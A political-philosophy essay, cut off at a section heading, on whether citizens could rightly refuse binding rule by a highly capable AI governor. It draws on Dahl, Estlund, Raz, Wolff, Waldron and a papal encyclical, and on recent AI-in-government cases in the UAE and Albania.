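# Refusing Rule by Artificial Intelligence: Arguments from Human Dignity and Non-Negotiable Values

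## The question, and one test case

AI rule means that people must obey the decisions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, not merely consider them. Much of the worry about it is that such a system would govern badly or turn against the people under it. But suppose an AI system posed no such danger and would govern people better than they govern themselves. Would they still have good reason to refuse its authority? If so, could longer lives or greater wealth outweigh that reason?

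Philosophers asked a version of this question about human rulers long before computers existed. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed it as "guardianship", the claim that those who know best should govern. Part of his reply rested on the fact that no identifiable group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue that governing demands. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that an AI far more capable than any human might have the required knowledge. If it did, that part of Dahl's reply would no longer apply, and the case against guardianship would need other support.

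The question is also now practical. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that within two years it would move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The Cabinet approved a strategy for this in late November, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. Some writers want to go much further, including the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Schmidt and Sorota cite surveys from 2025 as evidence that people already trust AI systems over democratic ones.

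### Advice, execution and binding rule

An AI system can take part in government by advising officials, who then decide. It can also carry out decisions that people have made, as when software pays a pension at the rate a parliament has set. AI rule occurs only when the system itself makes binding decisions, such as ordering a firm to close its factory.

The UAE Cabinet's AI system is advisory. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, in September 2026 the Cabinet approved 32 AI advisers, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter that comes before ministers and recommend what to do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, with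 warnings about the program's limits. On Rost's reading, the ruling likewise let COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it.

Albania's government has described the same AI system both as making binding decisions and as supporting human ones. In September 2025 it appointed the system, Diella, as a minister, and Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. That would have given it binding authority over a narrow field. In 2026 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new procurement model in which technology supports every step but humans make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. But in the same speech he placed the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids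 under Diella's supervision. This leaves the official who signs the contract with less to decide than the signature implies.

So what happens when the human disagrees is a better test of whether an AI advises or rules than signatures and job titles, which don't settle the question. The AI is advising a minister if she can reject its recommendation, knows enough to see when she should, and occasionally does. If she always signs because she can't judge the matter and every objection she ever raised turned out to be mistaken, the AI rules. Rost argues that judges can keep a program like COMPAS in an advisory role because the gap in ability is modest and they can still form their own view. It is much less clear whether anyone could do so with a vastly more capable adviser.

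The line between carrying out rules and governing is also blurred, because the more the rules leave open, the more governing is done by whoever applies them. A program that pays pensions at a fixed rate decides nothing, but one that must judge whether a claimant has made "reasonable efforts" to find a job is partly deciding what the law requires.

### Objections about results, and objections that survive good results

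People often picture an AI governor as an optimiser, a system that picks the action whose results score highest on some measure. In the usual version, the system forecasts the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and adds up the products to get the action's score. Suppose it must choose between a flood barrier and a cancer screening programme, and the measure is lives saved. There is a 10% chance of a flood that would kill 2,000 people without the barrier, so the barrier scores 200. Screening would save 150 people for certain, so it scores 150 and the optimiser builds the barrier.

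If the residents had voted for screening, their vote would not change the score unless whoever wrote the measure had given votes some weight. Even then, a large enough number of lives would outweigh the vote. The procedure has no step for determining whose decision it was.

Some objections to handing government to such a system are instrumental, meaning that they concern what AI rule would lead to. The system may err because its forecasts are wrong or its measure leaves out something that matters. It may turn hostile and pursue its own ends against the people it governs. Or somebody may capture it, and a case in Albania illustrates how this could happen. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. These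 objections are serious, and perhaps decisive against any system a government could install today, but better engineering and honest officials would answer them, at least in principle.

A non-instrumental objection is one that would remain even if the results were the best available. *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues, for example, that where someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, for reasons that go beyond the bias, inaccuracy and unexplained outputs of current AI. Another such objection concerns epistocracy, which is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI, then defends one that does apply, however good the AI becomes at finding the correct decision.

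Non-instrumental objections mostly appeal to one of three values. Dignity is a standing that every person has equally and that nobody can exchange for anything of equal value. People have personal autonomy when they run their own lives by their own judgement. A people has collective self-government, or self-rule, when it makes the rules it lives under. Having one of these values does not guarantee the others. An AI governor might end self-rule completely while leaving everyone free to choose a job, a spouse and a religion, and giving them more options by making them richer. A self-governing people can also pass laws that leave some of its members very little room to run their own lives.

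In real arguments, people mix the two kinds of objection. Someone who says that a machine has no business governing people may be expressing a belief about authority or a suspicion that things will go wrong, and may not know which. We can test this by assuming that the results are good and asking whether the person still objects; if not, the objection was about results.

One difficulty with this method is deciding what counts as a result. If self-rule counts as a good result, then an AI that abolishes it has not produced the best results, and the question is settled by definition. The stipulation therefore has to cover goods such as health, income and safety, and leave the value of self-rule open.

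Another difficulty is that citizens may have to take it on trust that an AI governs better. Rost argues that a ruler vastly more capable than the ruled may be the only party able to tell whether the official measures of success still track what people care about. This is a strong objection to believing the claim in practice, but a weaker one to supposing it for the sake of argument, particularly if people can count the results for themselves.

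To isolate the non-instrumental objections, one has to assume that the AI succeeds, not just that it means well. Rost assumes an AI that at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, and still finds serious failures. Some of these concern results; for instance, a single system at the top of government is a single point of failure, and even a well-intentioned AI can break down.

### The test case

The test case is an invented country of 10 million people. An AI governor makes its public decisions, and officials, courts and police carry them out. Compared with the country's elected governments, the governor prevents 20,000 early deaths a year and raises incomes by 30%. The figures are accurate, and citizens can check them against death certificates and pay slips. Rich and poor people in every region share the gains. The governor does not lie, nobody has captured it, and it will keep performing this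 well.

Refusing the governor's rule would mean giving up large benefits. The governor postpones twenty thousand deaths a year, which is one person in every 500, or about 55 people a day. A rich country of this size has something like 100,000 deaths a year in all, so this is roughly one death in five. A household that lived on 40,000 a year now lives on 52,000. But the country was not starving or near collapse under its elected governments. Its people could go back to governing themselves and live tolerably well, as many countries do.

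This description leaves five features open, and an objection may depend on any of them.

The governor may or may not be removable. In the removable version, citizens can dismiss it by a vote, and human institutions are still able to take over its work. This is a revocable delegation, a transfer of decisions that the people who made it can reverse in practice. Rost observes that a formal power to override the system is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it, and a country whose officials no longer know how to draw up a budget may have only the formal power. Philosophers who object to domination, which means living under a power one does not control, care most about whether the delegation is revocable.

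It may also be understandable or opaque. Rost distinguishes ordinary opacity from incomprehensibility. Defendants could not see how COMPAS worked because its developer claimed this was a trade secret, but a court order or better tools could in principle have revealed it. Citizens could not follow an incomprehensible governor's reasoning even if it published everything, because the reasoning would involve steps that no human mind can take.

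The governing AI may be an agent with a will, which has aims and could have chosen otherwise, or a system that applies published rules, like an enormous tax table. Some people who would resent being ruled by such an agent might tolerate the rule-based system. An optimiser fits neither description well. It does not need to have ambition or spite, but no rulebook contains its decisions in advance, so a citizen cannot look up what it will require of him next year.

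Its scope may be limited or general. A limited governor might control flood defence and interest rates while elected bodies keep everything else. Rost doubts that such limits would last. Rost expects that legislatures impressed by the results would hand over more fields one at a time, each by a proper vote, and that in an emergency the system would exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards. The borders between fields are also vague. These are concerns about how limited rule would develop, so the test case holds the limits fixed in order to judge limited rule on its merits.

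Finally, the people may have voted to accept the governor, or somebody may have imposed it on them. There are cases in between. A podcast from the research group Forethought discusses elected AI representatives alongside a gradual shift in which humanity loses control without ever formally handing it over. Even if there was a vote, after forty years most of those living under the governor will have had no part in choosing it.

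Five features with two settings each give 32 versions of the country. In the mildest, the AI governor can be removed and understood, applies rules, has a short list of powers, and has majority support. In the most extreme, it can't be removed or understood, follows its own will, and has power over everything, and nobody asked for it. Almost anyone can find an objection to the extreme version, but an objection that applies only there is an objection to being unable to remove a ruler, or to having one imposed, and would apply to a human ruler too. An objection to AI rule as such must also apply to the mildest version. This is why the features are changed one at a time.

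### Declining, withdrawing and disobeying

Refusing an authority can mean declining to set it up, withdrawing it once it exists, or disobeying it while it is in force. A reason that justifies one of these may not justify the others.

If the country declines to set up the governor, it forgoes benefits it never had. 20,000 people a year will die early who need not have, but nobody breaks a law or lets down anyone who was relying on the system. Withdrawing later takes away benefits that people already have. By then they have planned their retirements around the higher incomes and their hospitals around the governor's budgets, and some patients would not survive the change. One could argue that withdrawing therefore needs a stronger reason than declining did. One could also argue that people who have lived under the governor know what they are rejecting, while people who declined it in advance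 could not.

Citizens decline or withdraw an authority together, by a vote or something like one, but a person can disobey alone. If a factory owner ignores a limit on what he may discharge into a river, his neighbours bear the consequences. He may also have good reason to keep to the limit whoever set it, since poisoning a river is wrong with or without an order against it. Showing that the governor has no right to rule would therefore not show that people may ignore all its orders.

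A citizen can thus vote against the governor, campaign for its removal and pay the taxes it sets in the meantime without contradiction. But if the governor cannot be removed, a citizen who lost the original vote, or was born after it, can refuse its rule only by disobeying.

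## Whether deciding better gives a right to rule

A citizen who disobeys the AI governor may harm other people, but she wrongs the governor only if it has a right to her obedience. Philosophers call such a right practical authority. Within set limits, people under a practical authority have a duty to comply because it directed them to, whatever the directive requires. A ruler is legitimate if it has a right to rule, not just the power to make people comply. The governor in the test case has that power, and it decides better than anyone else would. The question is whether deciding better makes it legitimate.

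### Rule by those who know

Plato thought that deciding better does give a right to rule. The *Republic* compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. They dismiss the one man who has studied the stars as a useless stargazer. If ruling is a skill like navigation, the people who have mastered it should do it. Plato's city therefore trains its rulers, the guardians, until they are about fifty, and forbids them private property and families so that they gain nothing from office.

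Modern defenders of epistocracy usually ask for less. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, keeps elections but would let people vote only after they had shown some competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He starts with three imagined juries, one that ignores the trial, one that relies on conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Even if the defendants were guilty, they would have no duty to accept these verdicts, and the state would act unjustly in enforcing them. Brennan draws from this a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take someone's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects greatly, through a decision made incompetently or by people who are incompetent or morally unreasonable. Voters impose decisions of this kind on each other, so citizens have a right to a competent electorate just as defendants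 have a right to a competent jury.

This supports the AI governor less than it seems to, because the principle only requires a minimum level of competence. A jury that listens and reasons carefully meets it, even if another jury would have made fewer mistakes. In the test case, 20,000 more people died early each year under the elected governments than under the AI governor, but those governments still ran the country tolerably well, and the fact that an excellent governor did better doesn't make them incompetent.

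A defender of AI rule could reply that the minimum rises as the alternatives improve. Doctors once had to set broken bones by feel, but a doctor who did so today with an X-ray machine in the next room would be negligent. A parliament that ignored the governor's forecasts might also be negligent. But this would oblige parliament only to consult the governor, not to obey it, just as a patient may still refuse an operation after the doctor has looked at the X-ray.

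### Handing decisions to a better moral judge

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the far more ambitious case in his 2026 essay for Forethought that AI should take most high-stakes decisions. He expects AI to become more virtuous than people because its makers design it with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped people without any. He also expects it to become much more intelligent than people, and thinks technology may soon change too fast for human deliberation to keep up.

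The AI he has in mind would reflect on moral questions and revise its views, rather than simply apply the values people hold now. Past societies routinely tortured prisoners and persecuted minorities, and he thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. He suggests that our errors may include neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of digital minds, meaning conscious beings that exist as software.

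That is why he does not think advice would be enough. The errors that last longest are the ones people least want to correct, so people would ignore the AI's advice where they most needed it. He also does not want a human veto, which he compares to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

Adelstein would not yet hand most critical decisions to AI. He first wants strong evidence that the AI is not secretly pursuing other aims, either from consistently good behaviour when it could have misbehaved or from research into its inner workings. He also wants it to be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge, and willing to revise its values. Its preferences should change only for good reasons. It should be intelligent enough for whatever it decides, and immensely superior to people before it decides most things. It should have a record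 of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, and people should first spend a period making the big decisions in consultation with it.

If the handover comes early, he would ideally make it reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But he denies that human control is the safe default. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no obvious reason why AI control that might pass back to humans is riskier than human control that might pass to AI. Forethought's podcast with him also discusses the opposite option, people binding themselves not to take control back.

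He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by saying he expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings than it included. That reply does not apply to the test case, where all 10 million citizens are human. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe, which would leave the people of the test case governing themselves.

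His remaining suggestion, which he calls plausible but does not try to prove, is that democratic participation may matter only for its results. He points out that we already bar children from voting, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. But the cancer example also counts against his suggestion, because the scientists who develop a drug do not get to order anyone to take it.

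Most reader replies on Forethought's site were about results. One reader feared that whoever could rewrite the AI would capture every institution at once. Adelstein answered that an AI under the sway of a company or a state would presumably not be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for society to hand over power, and then rewrite the AI. Others doubted that there are moral truths for an AI to find, or that anyone has the data to strike a fair compromise between the values of billions of people.

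The test case sets aside the fear of capture, but some replies would hold even if the AI governed well. One reader had an AI write a critique, which included the objection that people have legitimate interests in autonomy and dignity as well as in good decisions. Another quoted the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which has to walk ten steps for each peck of food but would still rather not live in a cage. A more sympathetic reader argued that most people have no real political power now and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent emperor.

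### Which of Dahl's objections needed human guardians

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl doubted that guardians would know enough to rule, that they would want what was good for people even when it was not in their own interest, and that anyone could reliably choose such guardians.

Some of these doubts depended on the guardians being human. Power tempts people to serve themselves, which is why Plato took away the guardians' property, but an AI need not have private interests. Each human expert also knows only a narrow field. An economist who understands interest rates knows little about epidemics, so a committee of experts still needs somebody to weigh their advice. A single AI system might know every field better than that field's specialists.

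Dahl's point about trade-offs is harder to dismiss. An engineer can estimate how likely a reactor is to fail, but she can't work out from knowledge of reactors alone, however much she has, how much risk is worth accepting for cheaper electricity. If such questions have correct answers, an AI might find them, as Adelstein hopes. If they don't, nobody, however intelligent, can be an expert in them, and whoever governs is imposing one set of priorities when others are just as reasonable.

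Dahl also objected to comparing guardians to doctors. A patient can still refuse treatment or find another doctor, whereas people under guardians, human or not, have given up the final say. This objection applies fully to a governor that people cannot remove, but much less to one that they can dismiss by a vote and do without. He also thought that people grow morally by taking responsibility for decisions they make together. An AI's competence does not answer this second objection, and might strengthen it by leaving people fewer such decisions.

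### Experts and bosses

David Estlund grants Plato more than Dahl did. According to Brennan, Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) breaks the usual argument for epistocracy into these steps:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of those answers than others do.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the people who know less.

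Estlund accepts that there are correct answers and that some people know more of them, but he rejects the inference from knowledge to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to make him eat it, and he can say so while admitting that she knows better.

The citizens can ask the governor the same question, and it cannot answer by pointing to its record. The governor may still have authority, but that authority would have to come from something besides its knowledge. Brennan replies that his argument never relied on experts having a right to rule, because he claims only that incompetent people should not rule. This is a fair defence of his argument, but it does not help the governor, because ruling out incompetent people does not give anyone else the right to rule.

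One might object that the nutritionist is a bad example, because what a man eats is mostly his own business, whereas a voter who is wrong about flood defences may endanger other people. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, takes this difficulty seriously. He considers a right against "asymmetrical subjection", which means being under someone's legal power when that person is not equally under yours. In a democracy citizens are equally subject to one another, but under epistocracy some people have power over others who lack the same power over them.

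Estlund doubts that deciding better could give anyone an unlimited right to rule. Adults may interfere with young children's choices because of what he calls a competence gap, and a large enough gap might justify epistocracy too. But interference is justified only if the person interfering would choose better, the other person falls below some level of competence, and the interference prevents sufficiently serious mistakes.

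In the test case, the governor prevents serious mistakes, but the citizens seem competent enough, since they used to run a tolerable country. A defender of AI rule might answer that a sufficiently advanced AI is to adults as adults are to children. But authority over children is acceptable partly because parents should be preparing them to do without it, and the governor is not preparing the citizens to do without its rule.

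### Power that everyone could accept

Estlund's own case for democracy rests on a qualified acceptability requirement, which says that nobody may have authority over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He does not say exactly which points of view qualify, but many mistaken ones do. The requirement is a form of public reason, the idea that political power must be justified in terms that citizens can understand and accept. The philosopher John Danaher has adapted the requirement to government by algorithm.

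Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* explains Estlund's objection to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education probably makes people better voters, but educated people may also share biases, perhaps because of their class or race, that do more harm than their education does good. For Estlund, Mill's scheme is unacceptable if a reasonable person could believe this, even if it is false.

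An AI has no class or race, but a citizen might reasonably suspect that it had picked up a hidden bias from its makers. In the test case, she can check this suspicion against the death certificates and pay slips. Brennan remarks that nobody could reasonably object to a voting exam if indisputable evidence showed that it picked out competent voters, and an indisputable record would help the governor in the same way. But the record covers only deaths and incomes, so a citizen could accept every figure in it and still think that the governor sacrifices too much village life to economic growth. Estlund's requirement therefore rules out this governor only if disagreement about aims, and not just doubt about performance, counts as a reason to reject it.

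Mulligan objects that the argument from hidden bias would defeat democracy too. He proposes a viability constraint, under which an objection of this kind is sound only if it doesn't rule out every plausible form of government. He then applies Estlund's reasoning to ordinary voters. Condorcet's jury theorem is a well-known case for their competence. It holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose correctly between two options, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. On Mulligan's figures, if a despot is right 98% of the time and each voter only 52% of the time, the voters do better than the despot once there are more than 2,633 of them.

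But a reasonable person could believe that voters' biases cancel this advantage. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan's evidence that voters systematically underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies finding that racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008. The test case also supports him. If ten million independent voters were each right 52% of the time, the majority would almost always be right, so if the governor does much better than the governments they elect, the theorem's assumptions probably do not hold in that country.

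Estlund replies that democracy is the default, because unequal voting places some people formally and permanently under others and so needs extra justification. Mulligan answers that if coercive power is what needs justifying, the default should be no government. He also points out that Mill's scheme gives everyone a vote, so it seems democratic by Estlund's own definition.

The point about Mill does not apply to AI rule, under which nobody's vote decides the laws. If Mulligan's constraint is right, suspecting the governor of hidden bias is not enough to condemn it, since people can suspect any ruler. The governor's standing above the citizens may still be objectionable in itself. Brennan adds that most democracies already break Estlund's requirement by setting a voting age, because a reasonable person could dispute any particular age. He does not think this is a terrible injustice. Even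 Estlund asks why acceptability to so many mistaken people should matter more than significantly better and more just decisions, and he leaves the question open.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account of authority is more promising for the governor because it ties the right to rule to how well the ruler serves the ruled. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's, and he calls his answer the service conception. Placani illustrates it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina.

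Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The board should consider what matters to the members, such as a safe marina, and not one director's quarrel with the toy shop.

According to the normal justification thesis, the board normally has authority over a member if she is likely to act more in line with the reasons that apply to her by treating its rules as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These reasons apply whether or not she recognises them. If the board knows more than she does about accidents and tides, she will make fewer mistakes by keeping to its rules than by judging each case herself.

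According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh, rather than being added to them. Raz compares this to a court's judgment, after which the parties may not argue the same case again. A member who thinks the children's fun outweighs the danger may not act on that view, because the board has already weighed the two. Raz calls such a directive an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It defeats the reasons within its scope because of the kind of reason it is, however strong they are, but it excludes no reasons outside that scope.

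The independence condition limits all this to matters in which acting on the right reasons is better than deciding for oneself. Water toys are one such matter, since hardly anyone needs to decide about them personally. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that the condition chiefly protects autonomy. People partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships, and they cannot do that if somebody else chooses for them.

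The factory owner who wants to discharge waste into the river already has a strong reason not to poison the people downstream, but he does not know how much the river can absorb or what the other factories are putting into it. The governor knows both, so the owner will do better by keeping to its limit than by working out his own, and he may not exceed that limit just because his own estimate is higher. On Raz's account, the governor has authority over him in this matter, even if nobody voted for it.

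Suppose the governor also chose people's spouses, and the couples it matched were happier and stayed together longer than others. It would still have no authority to make that choice, because people should choose their own spouses, even if they choose badly. The governor's right to rule would therefore cover some parts of life and not others.

An optimiser might also fail the dependence thesis. If it scores actions only by total income, its directives do not rest on the full range of reasons that apply to citizens, including those that come from their friendships, obligations and work they care about. Its directives might still be good for years, but only because income happened to rise along with the other things that mattered.

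Most political questions fall somewhere between river pollution and marriage, such as whether schools should teach in a minority language or whether the country should go to war to help an ally. It seems natural that a people should decide these questions for itself, but Raz's independence condition concerns a person deciding for herself. Even under an elected government, a citizen does not decide on war for herself. Parliament decides, and she may have voted for the losing side. To protect collective self-government, the condition would have to cover decisions that people make together, and its defenders would have to explain why making them together matters to someone who loses the vote.

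According to the *Minnesota Law Review*'s summary of Raz's article, some of his critics think political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, which he has left out. The bond might come from consent or from membership of a community. On Kirby's reading, Raz thinks consent can make the difference when a government just misses the other conditions for authority, but cannot in general justify an authority that fails them. A governor imposed on a country could therefore have nearly as much authority as one its people had chosen.

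Someone can do well to follow another person without owing them obedience. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, explains the appeal of the normal justification thesis by comparing it with the case for taking advice. But a man who ignores excellent advice is only foolish and doesn't wrong his adviser. Raz could reply that the reasons at stake include duties to other people, so the factory owner who breaks the limit does commit a wrong. But he wrongs his neighbours, and it is still unclear why he should owe anything to the governor.

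### Knowing that a ruler is legitimate

Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. Otherwise, anyone who obeyed the right ruler would have done so by luck. Not everyone has to investigate, but a reasonable investigation would have to show them that the authority meets both conditions, and the investigation should be more thorough when there is more to gain from obeying.

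The citizens in the test case are in a good position to investigate, because they can see that deaths have fallen and incomes have risen without following the governor's reasoning. Airline passengers likewise know, without understanding how the pilot flies, that she does it better than they would. Even an incomprehensible governor could therefore meet this condition in some matters. But national totals do not show how well it governs in each matter. Its record in preventing floods, for example, is poor evidence about whether it should decide what schools teach.

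Placani doubts that people can know what Raz's account requires them to know. In one argument, she distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. If citizens would do better by treating the governor's directives as binding, they have a reason to act as if the governor were legitimate, but Placani argues that this gives them no reason to believe that it is. Raz could reply that legitimacy normally consists in meeting his conditions, so evidence that a governor meets them is evidence that it is legitimate. Placani's argument will mainly persuade people who already think that legitimacy requires more than meeting those conditions.

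Her other arguments are stronger against an AI governor. Sometimes nobody can compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it oneself, and Raz concedes that it is then undetermined whether a person is subject to authority. A highly capable governor would make such cases common. For example, it might know that one treatment would give a patient four more years of life than the one she prefers. Those years would matter a great deal, but so would deciding for herself how to spend the end of her life.

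Placani also objects that Raz never fully explains "right reason", although people need to know whether an authority brings them closer to it. For deaths and incomes, they have a standard that almost everyone accepts. For war or schooling, they would have to check the governor's judgement against their own, which the governor's is meant to improve on. Raz's conditions also require people to keep assessing an authority, but under the pre-emption thesis they should not act on the reasons they would use to assess it. This last difficulty seems manageable, since people can review a ruler's record every few years without reopening each decision, but only if they can tell a good record from a bad one.

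### Obedience and one's own judgement

Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that almost no government could be legitimate. Wolff holds that a responsible person has a duty to decide for himself what he ought to do. On a sinking ship he may follow the captain's orders because people would die in the confusion if he didn't, but then he is acting on his own judgement. Obeying authority would mean complying because the captain commanded it. Wolff concludes that nobody can accept authority and remain autonomous. The only exception he found was a direct democracy that makes every law by unanimous vote, since everyone in it has agreed to each one.

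If Wolff is correct, the AI governor has no right to rule, and the elected governments before it had none either. His argument therefore gives citizens no reason to prefer one to the other.

Raz thinks Wolff's kind of anarchist misunderstands autonomy. People can be autonomous without deciding every question on its merits, because they can use their judgement to recognise that in certain matters they would do best to follow someone else, as they do when they take advice. A citizen who has studied the governor's record and decides to follow its pollution limits is still relying on her own judgement.

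Her neighbour may have studied the same record and honestly remained unconvinced. Kirby argues that Raz's answer works only if a ruler has authority solely over people who believe, on reliable grounds, that the ruler meets Raz's conditions. Raz supports this requirement in some passages but not in others. If it applies, the governor has no authority over the neighbour, and a government that can bind only those who already accept it will struggle to collect taxes. If the requirement is dropped, the governor can bind the neighbour, but he is no longer following his own judgement, which is what Wolff objected to.

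### What people may do if the governor is illegitimate

The factory owner's duty not to poison the river shows that people should sometimes do what a directive requires even if they have no duty to obey whoever issued it. He had that duty before the governor set any limit. In other cases, the reason to comply arises only because the governor issued the directive. If it orders everyone to drive on the left from the first of May, and most drivers will do so, anyone who keeps to the right will endanger others. A directive can also be evidence. When the governor closes a bridge that looks sound, its record gives drivers good reason to think the bridge is dangerous, and they should stay off it just as they should if a good engineer warned them.

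So illegitimacy matters mainly where a directive has no such support. The governor might order a man to exercise every morning. That may be excellent advice, but if the governor has no authority over him and nobody depends on his health, he does nothing wrong by staying in bed. He could also ignore an order to register his bicycle if the register served no purpose, although under a legitimate authority he might have had to register it anyway.

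Brennan distinguishes whether people have a duty to obey a decision from whether officials may enforce it. The police might be right to stop the factory owner by force, as a bystander might be, even if the owner had no duty to obey the governor as such. The governor's lack of authority also doesn't entitle anyone to sabotage its flood barriers, because the sabotage would drown the same people whoever ran them.

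## Human dignity as a reason to refuse

A citizen may accept that an AI governor knows best and will keep to its limits, but still find it degrading that a machine makes decisions about her at all. People who feel this way often say that AI rule offends human dignity. They may mean any of three things by dignity, which lead to different conclusions about the governor.

### Worth, rank and the image of God

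For most of its history, "dignity" meant high rank. Today it means a worth or status that everyone has without earning it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, that sense was not established in English or French before about 1830 to 1850.

Philosophers usually trace the modern idea of human dignity to Immanuel Kant, although historians dispute how much of it is his. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent, as a new bicycle can replace a stolen one. A person has dignity because no equivalent exists, which is why another child would not make up for one who died. Kant held that we must therefore always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get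 to work, but does her no wrong as long as he also treats her as someone with purposes of her own.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, admires this idea but thinks "dignity" is the wrong name for it, since Kant's German word, *Würde*, is closer to "worth". In Waldron's view, dignity is still a high rank, once held only by nobles and bishops and now held equally by everyone. We protect and treasure a valuable painting, but we owe a person of high rank respect and a degree of deference, which includes asking for their opinion.

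Waldron finds this rank in the ordinary workings of law. Legislators publish rules and rely on people to apply them to their own conduct, rather than driving them like cattle with a prod. Lawmakers who set a standard such as "reasonable care" trust ordinary people to work out what it requires. In a dispute, a tribunal has to hear the person and respond to her arguments, because applying a rule to a human being "involves paying attention to a point of view".

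On this account, a governor that applies published rules respects people more than an optimiser does. The factory owner can read a published limit and keep to it himself, but under an optimiser he can only wait for instructions. Waldron cites the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by unpublished laws was an affront to their dignity. But an optimiser could turn its decisions into rules and announce them a year ahead, though with some loss of precision. Human rulers have also governed by secret decree, so the objection is to governing without published rules, not to AI rule as such.

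In the religious sense, people have dignity because God made them in his image. Their worth does not depend on what they can do, so Pope John Paul II insisted that it belongs fully to the unborn and the dying. In May 2026 Leo XIV applied this teaching to AI in his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. Häggström reports in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* that Leo acknowledges that handing decisions to AI is efficient but warns of the dangers and stresses accountability.

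Paragraph 99 bears most directly on the governor. Leo writes there that AI systems do not know "from within" what love or responsibility mean, and that they have no moral conscience, since they do not judge right and wrong or answer for the consequences of their actions. In paragraph 107 he adds that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral, and he wants communities to keep the chance to take part and ask questions. So a governor with excellent values might still not satisfy him if the public had never discussed those values.

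Leo gives no argument for paragraph 99, as the philosopher Joshua Hochschild points out in *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (National Catholic Register, 2026). Leo could have cited the Church's teaching that God creates each soul directly, or the philosophical case, going back to Aristotle, that a human being is more than matter. He could also have appealed to common sense, but Hochschild notes that people no longer agree on what counts as common sense about machines. The paragraph therefore gives readers who think an AI might have an inner life no reason to change their minds.

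A citizen can believe that human beings have a special dignity without accepting Leo's theology. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt argues that people's importance to one another comes before any religious or ethical theory. We give each other names instead of numbers, we treat the dead with solemnity although their intelligence has gone, and we do not see human bodies as food, even when nobody has killed to obtain them. This plausibly explains why people matter to each other, but it does not yet show that something outside these relationships must not make decisions about them.

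### The argument that AI rule treats people as objects

Someone could draw on any of these ideas of dignity to argue as follows:

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. A decision about a person respects her only if whoever makes it can grasp what a person is.
3. An AI cannot grasp this.
4. So an AI's binding decisions about people violate their dignity.

Nothing in the argument depends on how well the AI decides, so it would count against even the governor in the test case.

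Almost everyone agrees that people are not mere objects, but it is less clear what this forbids. An optimiser that builds a flood barrier instead of funding cancer screening adds up lives, which may look like putting a price on people. Officials in Britain's health service already compare the cost of a drug with the years of healthy life it adds, and few patients conclude that the officials see them as objects. If adding up lives were enough to violate dignity, elected governments would violate it in every budget. The dignity argument against AI rule therefore has to depend on who or what adds up the lives.

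### Lotteries, speed cameras and indifferent officials

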